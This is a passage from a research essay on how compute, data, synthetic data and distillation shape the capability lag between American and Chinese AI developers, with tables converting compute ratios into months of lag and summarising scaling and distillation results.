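Measured progress has been much faster than that calculation implies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes an update in which the horizon doubled about every three and a half months for models released since 2024. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 11.5 times a year. If compute alone explained the trend, ten times the compute would allow tasks about three times as long on the old estimate, and nine times as long on the new one. Prediction error on ordinary text would then badly understate how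 much compute improves models' abilities. Alternatively, much of the growth may have come from better training methods and tools that a follower can copy.

At the faster pace, the AI of a country seven months behind can complete tasks only a quarter as long as the leader's AI can. If the lag stays the same, so does that ratio, but the gap in hours grows.

Fogelson and colleagues use one trend to plot success rates and time horizons for a leader and a developer with a fixed budget, both starting at GPT-4's level in March 2023. With their constants, the gap in success rates on one-hour tasks is widest after about three and a half years, when the leader succeeds 83% of the time and the other developer 49%. After ten years both succeed at least 97% of the time, but the leader's time horizon is about 14,000 hours and the other's is 67. They note that these figures are illustrations, and nobody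 should expect the leader's time horizon to keep doubling every seven months for ten years.

The right measure for policy depends on the capability. Much of the harm from helping a novice make a weapon comes once a model passes a fixed threshold, so compute controls would delay a rival from reaching that threshold but not stop it. Cyberattack and defence are closer to a contest, where the better side may keep winning however small its lead. Fogelson and colleagues call such rewards positional and exclude them from their framework.

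### Economic returns

Fogelson and colleagues treat revenue as an especially important measure because a leader can keep multiplying its spending only if income keeps up. They leave open how the gap in economic returns develops, a question that Hao and Merrill's model partly answers. In their model, each customer buys only if an AI model is good enough for their purposes, so a better one attracts more customers and commands a higher price. The parameter γ describes how quickly the extra demand runs out as quality rises.

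When γ is above zero, the price approaches a ceiling as compute grows, and a compute leader's advantage fades. When γ is zero, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the price. When γ is below zero, the advantage grows. Hao and Merrill calculate that current spending on training is more than would maximise profit if γ were zero. That spending would be justified if γ were about −0.77, where the price rises almost in proportion to quality.

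If that figure is right, the returns to leading would be durable. But it is inferred from what companies spend, so it describes what would have to be true for the spending to pay off. The companies could be wrong, or they could be spending to keep up with each other, a possibility the model excludes by assuming a monopolist.

### What small differences have meant so far

Until November 2026, outsiders had little data on the errors of leading models. Pachocki (2026) then published the figures for OpenAI's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 47%. The model behind the first ChatGPT and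 one that does new mathematics therefore differ by 0.23 in error, so small gaps are hard to dismiss.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the error declined by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. Seven months of progress reduced the error by 0.013 at the old rate and 0.09 at the new one. For a follower that stayed seven months behind, the gap in error would have widened sevenfold, whereas a smooth scaling law predicts that it would narrow.

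gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so two years of research and a stock of unused compute took effect together. If so, the jump is a delayed catch-up with the scaling law and will not last. The figures also come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

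Models can also become far more capable while their error barely changes. Mowshowitz points out that this happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The improvement came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

About half of the recent progress in open-weight models came from something other than better pretraining, so a pretraining scaling law misses it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining error, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to closed frontier models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing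 the frontier*, likewise notes when discussing Anthropic's figures that pretraining error leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

The clearest formulas for reinforcement learning come from board games. In Hex, Pentago and Connect Four, researchers found that each doubling of training compute adds a fixed number of points to a program's Elo rating, the scale used in chess. A given difference in Elo corresponds to a fixed chance of winning, so two players with a constant ratio of compute would keep the same odds against each other as both improved, at least until they approached perfect play. If contests between AI systems work like this, a country with more compute would keep its advantage in them as long as the ratio stayed the same.

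For language models, the evidence is mostly breaks in trends. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, reports that the top score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024, as developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about two times, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and that large-scale reinforcement learning may explain both. If so, a developer can get the same boost a year or more after a rival does, which helps followers.

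The boost from reinforcement learning may also be temporary. Developers started out using very little compute for it, so they could multiply that amount quickly at little cost. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining, its compute can grow only as fast as developers' total compute, and a shortage of chips will hold a country back more.

More inference compute also improves answers, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts and a computer can check each answer. With ten attempts it succeeds 89% of the time, and with a hundred almost always. A tenfold compute advantage therefore adds 69 percentage points when the rival can make one attempt, but only 11 when the rival can make ten. Real tests mix easy and very hard problems, so scores rise more slowly than this but still level off. In 2025, Ord found sharply diminishing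 returns to inference on METR's time horizon, though time horizons have no ceiling in principle.

These formulas apply to compute spent on a single task. A country with ten times the inference compute can also run ten times as many agents on different tasks, and the formulas don't imply that the extra agents are worth less. The value of those agents depends on how much useful work there is for them.

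### Turning a compute gap into months

A ratio of compute converts into a lag if both sides' effective compute grows at the same steady rate:

lag in years = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Fogelson and colleagues use a growth rate of 11.5-fold a year, the product of 4.1 for training compute and 2.8 for algorithmic progress. At that rate, a tenfold compute gap is a lag of about 11 months. A sevenfold gap, roughly the ratio between the United States and China, is a lag of about 10 months, compared with 17 months if only growth in training compute is counted. A seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of only about fourfold.

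Both growth rates come from 2022 and 2024 studies, and newer estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress of only 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of 3 to 4 times a year, and *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests 4.5 times a year once post-training is included.

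The most important figure for a follower is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate is based on the models that reached each level with the least compute, so it describes the most efficient followers, not typical ones. The table combines each estimate with compute growth of 4.1 times a year.

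| Yearly gain from better methods | Lag from a tenfold gap | Lag from a sevenfold gap | Compute gap equal to a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Gundlach) | 15 months | 12 months | 3 times |
| 2.8 (Fogelson and colleagues) | 11 months | 10 months | 4 times |
| 4.5 (*What's going on with AI progress and trends*) | 9 months | 8 months | 5 times |
| 16 (MIRI, low) | 7 months | 6 months | 11 times |
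| 60 (MIRI, high) | 5 months | 4 months | 25 times |

A sevenfold compute gap is consistent with a seven-month lag if the compute needed to catch up falls about sevenfold each year, which is well within these estimates. The lag can therefore be explained without any special Chinese advantage. The gap in compute behind the best models may also be smaller than the national ratio, and Chinese developers may save compute by training on the outputs of American models, which the formula does not account for.

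New methods take time to reach the follower, and at the 2.8 rate, a six-month delay adds about two and a half months to its lag. Many methods also help large training runs more than small ones. Pretraining became an estimated 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, can account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. If that factor grew steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 30% larger for a leader with ten times the follower's compute. One such method makes little difference, but a decade of them could turn a tenfold gap in chips into a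 much larger gap in effective compute.

The lag also depends on how fast training compute grows across the field. If it tripled each year instead of quadrupling, and methods improved 2.8-fold a year, the same sevenfold gap would mean a lag of 11 months. If compute stopped growing in both countries and only methods improved, at the same rate, the lag would be 23 months.

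## Experiments on how much more human data helps

Under Hoffmann's scaling law, extra compute helps only if the developer also has more text to train on, so America's stock of chips could lose value when text runs short. Most of that text is public, and it is what economists call nonrival, meaning that one company's use of it leaves just as much for others. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that society gains when many firms use the same data, although a firm that owns data may hoard it for fear of helping a competitor. A country can therefore gain a lasting advantage from data only if its developers get more out of the text that everyone has, or hold useful data that nobody else can get.

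### How much text a model needs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, pieces of text averaging about 0.8 of an English word. The lowest error for a given amount of compute came at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters that had trained on a quarter of the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

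Developers now often use far more text than that, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run than a big one of similar quality, which matters once millions of people use it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, or some 15 trillion tokens in total.

### Repeating the same text

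A developer that runs short of text can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models to measure what this costs. Their largest had 8.7 billion parameters. When they trained it on four passes over 44 billion tokens, its error was only 0.5% higher than when they trained it on one pass over 178 billion. They summarised the results in a formula, in which U is the amount of distinct text and r is the number of passes after the first:

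effective text = U · [1 + 15 · (1 − e^(−r/15))]

Training on the same text four times is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes can be equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested ways to make up for limited text. Mixing Python code into the training text worked as well as doubling the amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language. Filtering out poor text helped mainly when the collection was noisy.

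Newer experiments are less favourable to heavy repetition. The formula cannot describe overfitting, where a model's error rises because it has started to memorise its training text, and Muennighoff and colleagues removed most overfitted runs before fitting it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that Muennighoff and colleagues ran 214 of their 232 combinations of model size and data only once. When they ran a combination more than once, the results usually agreed closely, but in three cases they differed by as much as the errors of any formula fitted to the data.

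Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to distinct text. To test it, they trained the model that each formula recommended for 500 million tokens and the same compute. Muennighoff's formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the model's error was 2.96. Theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the error was 2.88.

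*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text, without relying on a formula. A second pass was worth 87 to 102% as much as new text. At 20 tokens per parameter, repeated text fell to half the value of fresh text after about five passes. Together, those five passes were worth three passes of fresh text, while Muennighoff's formula would give 4.5. At 300 tokens per parameter, repeated text took about ten passes to fall to half value, so developers who train small models for a long time can repeat more. The models had at most 361 million parameters, and nobody has published the same test near the frontier.

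The limit also depends on the method. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that diffusion models, which fill in a whole passage in stages instead of writing it in order, get more from repeated text than standard models do. A country could gain from knowing such a technique first, but all these results are public.

### When public text runs out

The fullest estimate of the supply is still *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). It put the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and repetition. It expected developers to have used all of this text between 2026 and 2032. The projected date is 2027 if developers train on five times as much text per parameter as Hoffmann's rule suggests, and 2025 if they train on a hundred times as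 much.

The same researchers had forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised this because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than books and scientific papers, which made their estimate of the stock of good text about five times larger. Muennighoff's results on repetition then raised the estimate another two to five times. Similar gains could postpone the date again.

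OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever have both said the supply of human data is exhausted or at its peak, but it argues that a great deal of private data remains. Developers turned to reinforcement learning and machine-generated text, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But the pretraining error of OpenAI's base models has fallen faster since February 2026 than before, so a shortage of text does not seem to be holding pretraining back yet.

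### Whom a shortage would help

A shortage of text could help the follower. If both countries have the same 300 trillion tokens and extra compute eventually stops improving a model trained on them, the follower will eventually reach the same limit as the leader. Chai and Xiong's results show such a limit on a tiny scale. For 500 million distinct tokens, they calculate that the best model has 164 million parameters and trains for 5.3 passes over the data, and that any further compute makes it worse.

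Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found a way to keep extra compute useful when data is limited. They trained on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual recipe, error started to rise after enough passes over the text. They increased weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The usual recipe would need about five times as much text to match this. On mathematical text, 4 billion tokens used this way did better than 73 billion used in the usual way.

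Compute can therefore substitute for text, which favours the country with more compute, but probably not for long. In Kim and colleagues' fit, making a single model ten times larger removes about nine-tenths of the error above the floor set by 200 million tokens of text. Under Hoffmann's law, where text grows too, ten times the compute removes only 30%. With a fixed stock of text, the leader and the follower would both come close to the floor after a few years of growth in compute, so the gap between them would almost vanish. But the experiment used less than a millionth of the public stock of text, so it is weak evidence about where the floor lies for a frontier model.

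Companies do not act as if they expect this. In Hao and Merrill's model, when text is the limit, the most profitable training budget grows with the square of the available text and shrinks as chips get cheaper. Real training budgets have kept growing while chips have become cheaper. The companies may be making a mistake, but they seem to expect to find or make more data.

### Data that a developer can keep

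Developers buy many of their reinforcement learning tasks from specialist vendors. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI around the start of 2026, report that vendors sell a task (such as fixing a software bug), an environment to attempt it in (such as a copy of a spreadsheet program), and an automatic grader. The table combines the prices they report with those in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data vendors.

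| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's time | Up to $400 an hour | PYMNTS |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's actions, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | Huxiu |
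| Recording of a complete piece of work, in China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | Huxiu |
| Compute for training on one task | About $2,400 | Barber and Denain |

A task usually costs less than the compute a developer spends training on it. Total spending is also higher on compute. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research compute for 2026 was likely to cost about $19 billion. A developer with money but few chips could buy excellent tasks but be unable to make full use of them.

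Vendors can also sell the same task to several developers. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, according to Barber and Denain, so a developer that insists on them gets at most a quarter as many tasks for the same money.

Chinese developers buy from the same American vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, citing Forbes, reports that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with these vendors, including on some reinforcement learning environments. The New York Post's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) lists the vendors as Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing. American developers probably spend much more. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) reports that Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models.

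These sales could stop if the US government refuses contracts to vendors that also supply Chinese companies linked to the military, as Michael McCaul, a Republican member of Congress, wants. Chinese developers would then depend more on domestic vendors, which are six to twelve months behind American ones, according to Huxiu. One of these domestic vendors had only $30 million in orders when investors valued it at $1 billion, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. Such a rule would probably hurt Chinese developers for a while, but the American vendors' work should be easier to replace than advanced chips because it consists largely of hiring experts and checking what they produce.

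Data can also leak. Mercor suffered a cyberattack in March 2026, and Huxiu puts the loss at four terabytes of data. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that America's advantage in specialised data is rapidly disappearing.

Private records are the newest source of human data. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to use private messages at scale, because of legal obstacles and because rival companies hold them. According to Sina (2026), by August 2026 Mercor was trying to buy the code, emails and Slack conversations of start-ups that had closed or been taken over, offering up to several hundred thousand dollars. The United States may have more such material for sale because it has more software companies, but nobody seems to have measured this.

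### Whether use makes a model better

Each developer also collects conversations with its own customers and records of its agents at work, and has little reason to sell them. Research on other industries suggests that the value of such data can level off quickly. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) found that Amazon's sales forecast for a product improved as the company gathered a longer history of that product's sales, but adding more products to the data hardly helped. More users may likewise do little to improve an AI company's models, since the millionth request to tidy up an email probably adds little to the first thousand.

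*Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) presents a theoretical model in which a firm can learn from all its customers together, which improves the product for everyone, or from one customer's repeated use, which improves it for that customer. A chatbot that remembers a user's projects is an example of the second kind of learning. This makes the user reluctant to leave but does not bring the company's next model closer to the frontier.

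The comparison with Amazon is imperfect because forecasting sales is the same problem every year, while the work that AI agents attempt keeps getting harder. Records of recent failures show a developer what to train on next. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that use of a developer's agents creates a lasting advantage only if the resulting records improve whichever ability is currently scarce. It predicts that these records will be most informative in work such as programming, where people can see mistakes and correct them. But it also predicts that cheaper rivals will catch up fastest in this kind of work, because their agents can run tests and try again. Records of use may therefore improve agents most in the kinds of work where a lead is hardest to keep.

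Evidence that the loop works in practice is mostly indirect. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, can build training tasks from its users' data. Huxiu reports that a contact at DeepSeek advised the founder of a profitable Chinese app to give up the product and sell the data. But it also reports that Chinese developers have begun to test whether the data they buy improves their models, and have dropped vendors whose data was a mess. High prices show that developers expect these records to help. To show how much they help, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them and publish both results, which it has little commercial reason to do.

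### China's population and America's customers

People often credit China with a data advantage because it has a large population and a state that collects a lot of information about it. The best evidence for this comes from facial recognition. *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied Chinese firms that won contracts with public security agencies. Firms whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance video went on to develop substantially more commercial software than those that got less.

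That finding doesn't carry over easily to language models. Facial recognition systems need video of faces, but police and government records contain few of the worked examples of programming, mathematics or legal reasoning that language models need. State data could matter more for medicine, since *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical text among the scarcest kinds, along with good code, mathematics and non-English text. Neither state data nor the factory and vehicle data of Chinese firms has yet given China the leading general-purpose model.

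Population is a weaker argument. China already has more than twice as many AI users as the United States, and its developers still trail. This shows that a large domestic population is not enough to take the lead, though it doesn't prove that users' data is useless, because Chinese developers also have fewer chips.

American developers more plausibly have an advantage in usage data. They sell access to models that run on computers they control, so they can record what customers asked for and where the model failed, as far as their contracts and privacy rules allow. When someone downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer receives no records. American companies also have customers outside the United States, so counting only domestic users understates the data available to them.

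If this advantage were large, the American lead should grow as paid use grows, unless Chinese developers copy the resulting improvements as fast as American developers make them. Serving customers and training on their data both take a lot of compute, so the benefit of use depends partly on America's lead in chips.

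## Experiments on synthetic data and distillation

A developer that cannot find or buy enough human data can have models generate training data by rewriting existing text, writing solutions that a computer then checks, or setting problems for themselves. These methods turn compute into data, so they should favour the country with more chips. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower benefit from the leader's spending.

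### Rewriting existing text

In rewriting, a model turns the facts on a web page into a form more useful for training, such as a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare rewritten text with ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same error five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary text. The gain is probably smaller for frontier developers, because they filter their web text and Kang and colleagues did not.

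Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that rewriting part of the training text improved test scores even over a well-filtered baseline. Their models, with 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, averaged 13.8 out of 100 on 12 tests with the filtered text and up to 17.2 when half the text was rewritten.

Rewriting text into training data doesn't need a strong model. Kang and colleagues got better data from a model with 8 billion parameters than from one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion did no better than the one with 8 billion. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, a model with 1 billion parameters wrote better training data than one from the same family with 27 billion. Having a large model write new text from its own knowledge takes more compute than rewriting and covers fewer subjects, according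 to *BeyondWeb* (2025).

Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, or six days on 100 of them. At that rate, 1,000 chips could rewrite 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3, in 19 days. Any serious Chinese developer can afford that. The supply of human text limits rewriting, and the public part of that supply is the same for both countries. Rewriting stretches the supply by making poor pages usable. A model trained on half good text and half rewritten poor text scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for one trained on good text alone.

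### Checked solutions and self-play

In post-training, a model can attempt a problem many times while a verifier keeps the correct attempts. The quality of the verifier limits what the model can learn. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a simple statistical model in which a verifier accepts or rejects each synthetic example. Rejecting bad examples improves the next model at first, but over many rounds the model converges on the verifier's judgments, including its mistakes. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not the end point.

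Another experiment used images of handwritten digits, starting with a model trained on only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of training on its own filtered output, the model produced digits that looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degenerated.

A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming with almost no bias. This makes self-play possible, in which a model sets and solves its own problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) traces the idea to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model sets and solves puzzles about short programs. The model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples, and a computer runs the program to check the answer.

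In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applied the idea to repairing real software. They had a 9-billion-parameter model study records of its own successes and failures, then create new repair tasks aimed at its weaknesses. A task counted only if it referred to files that existed, ran reliably, and came with tests that failed before a correct repair and passed after it. After three rounds of 12,000 tasks each, the model solved 50.4% of the bugs in a standard test, up from 42.6%. An earlier self-play method with the same training budget reached 47.0%.

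With self-play, developers do not have to buy tasks, but they still need compute to create and test them and to train on them. The training compute usually costs more than buying the tasks would. If developers come to rely on self-play, data vendors and data budgets will matter less and chips will matter more, which favours the United States. The method itself spreads easily, as Alibaba's work shows.

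Most work has no such reliable checker. *G-Zero* (2026) reports that models can improve at open-ended tasks using only their own feedback. By Yi and colleagues' reasoning, these gains should level off once the model reaches the limits of its own judgement. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* uses a small amount of human supervision to keep self-play from drifting or losing variety. Human experts therefore remain valuable as verifiers, and either country can hire them.

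### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models get worse with each generation if they train on earlier models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this model collapse (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). They trained a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more about architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

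Rare material disappears first because a finite sample often misses it. If a phrase occurs once in a million sentences and a model writes half a million, the phrase has a 61% chance of never appearing, in which case the next model cannot learn it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most such experiments threw away the old data each time, whereas developers keep it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. The error rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. With images of faces, the error rose even when they kept the earlier data, but much more slowly than when they replaced it.

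They also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. When developers keep all the data, generation n adds only about 1/n² of the first generation's error, so the total never exceeds 1.64 times that error, however many generations follow.

| What each generation trains on | Error after 10 generations (first = 1) | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
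| The latest model's output, always the same amount | 10 | 100 |
| The latest model's output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all outputs so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Some of the dispute was about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Some researchers called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while others disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can easily avoid the catastrophic forms of collapse, but that losing rare material is a real risk.

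### When quality falls

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, text that a model invented was riskier to train on than text that it rewrote. Kang and colleagues had a model write textbooks from keywords. When these made up two-thirds of the training text, the resulting models were worse than those trained on web text alone. When they made up one-third, they helped once the training text passed about 20 billion tokens in total. Mixtures with rewritten text showed no such damage, although earlier work with a tiny model had found that even 1% synthetic data could cause collapse.

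Monotonous output also makes worse training data. In Niklaus and colleagues' study, one model followed the rewriting instructions perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 texts with the same word. Another finished only 68% of its worked solutions, but its writing was far more varied and its data produced better models.

Both teams found that models need some ordinary web text, but they disagree about how much. Kang and colleagues put the best share of rewritten text at about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores at 60 to 80%. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human writing, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used tests whose question-and-answer format resembles the rewritten text. Both studies used small models and a single generation of synthetic data, so they provide little evidence about slow losses over many generations.

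Developers can also change how they train models. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training method that ignores words the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are the most likely to be machine-written. With this method, models could train on over 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse began.

Collapse can also spread between developers whose models learn from each other. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) proves for several standard statistical methods that a model collapses if it keeps learning from any model with no direct or indirect link to a stable source such as human data. By this rule, a Chinese model that learns from American ones is safe as long as the American ones keep learning from human text. Collapse is therefore unlikely to widen or close the gap between the two countries.

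### What a student learns from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher". The student's developer needs access to the teacher but doesn't pay for the research and training behind it. In the best-known example, from early 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 answers from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The answers came to roughly 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Llama 3 trained on. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores on competition mathematics (AIME), other mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

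| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A single test can mislead readers about how much distillation achieves. On MATH, even the smallest student came fairly close to R1. But on GPQA, where guessing among the four options scores 25%, the largest student achieved about 80% of R1's margin over guessing and the smallest achieved less than 20%. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the students had already learned a great deal in pretraining.

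Controlled tests suggest that a student model gains most from distillation when it starts far behind. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model went from solving under 1% of a set of school mathematics problems to solving 52 to 55% after training on worked answers from American commercial models, compared with 3% after training on questions and final answers alone. On a harder set, it scored 12 to 16% after training on worked answers and 11% after training on final answers alone. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a more capable 7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing, solving 68.4% of a set of mathematics problems before distillation and 67.8% after, though its teacher was only twice its size and came from the same model family. Leading Chinese developers are more like the capable student than the weak one, so they may gain less from distillation.

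A better teacher does not always help the student. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) finds that students in pretraining benefit less once the teacher is too strong for them. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher combined up to 85 calls to a model on each problem. It improved almost every time the researchers allowed more calls, but a student with 1.7 billion parameters showed no clear improvement and never matched it. Changing the training recipe helped little, but a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher. Larger students take more compute to train and run, so a follower's own chips limit how much it can gain from distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation can even hurt performance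 on some tasks.

Researchers disagree about how distillation compares with reinforcement learning. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* reports that fewer than 920 distilled examples produced a better model than reinforcement learning alone. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost all cases, and that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either one alone. The theory in Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation*, suggests that distillation speeds up training more than it improves the final model, which fits with using it as a first step.

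In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argues that distillation now matters less than it did. Lambert says developers mainly use it to seed reasoning at the start of post-training, before a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. It probably helps most when a developer enters a field where others are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and good open-weight models can now serve as teachers too. If so, Chinese developers could partly replace American teacher models with Chinese ones.

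### How much of a compute gap distillation closes

Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation among other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large models they learned from. But people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to its small version only about 56% of the time. Small models do worse on other tests, especially those that require recalling facts.

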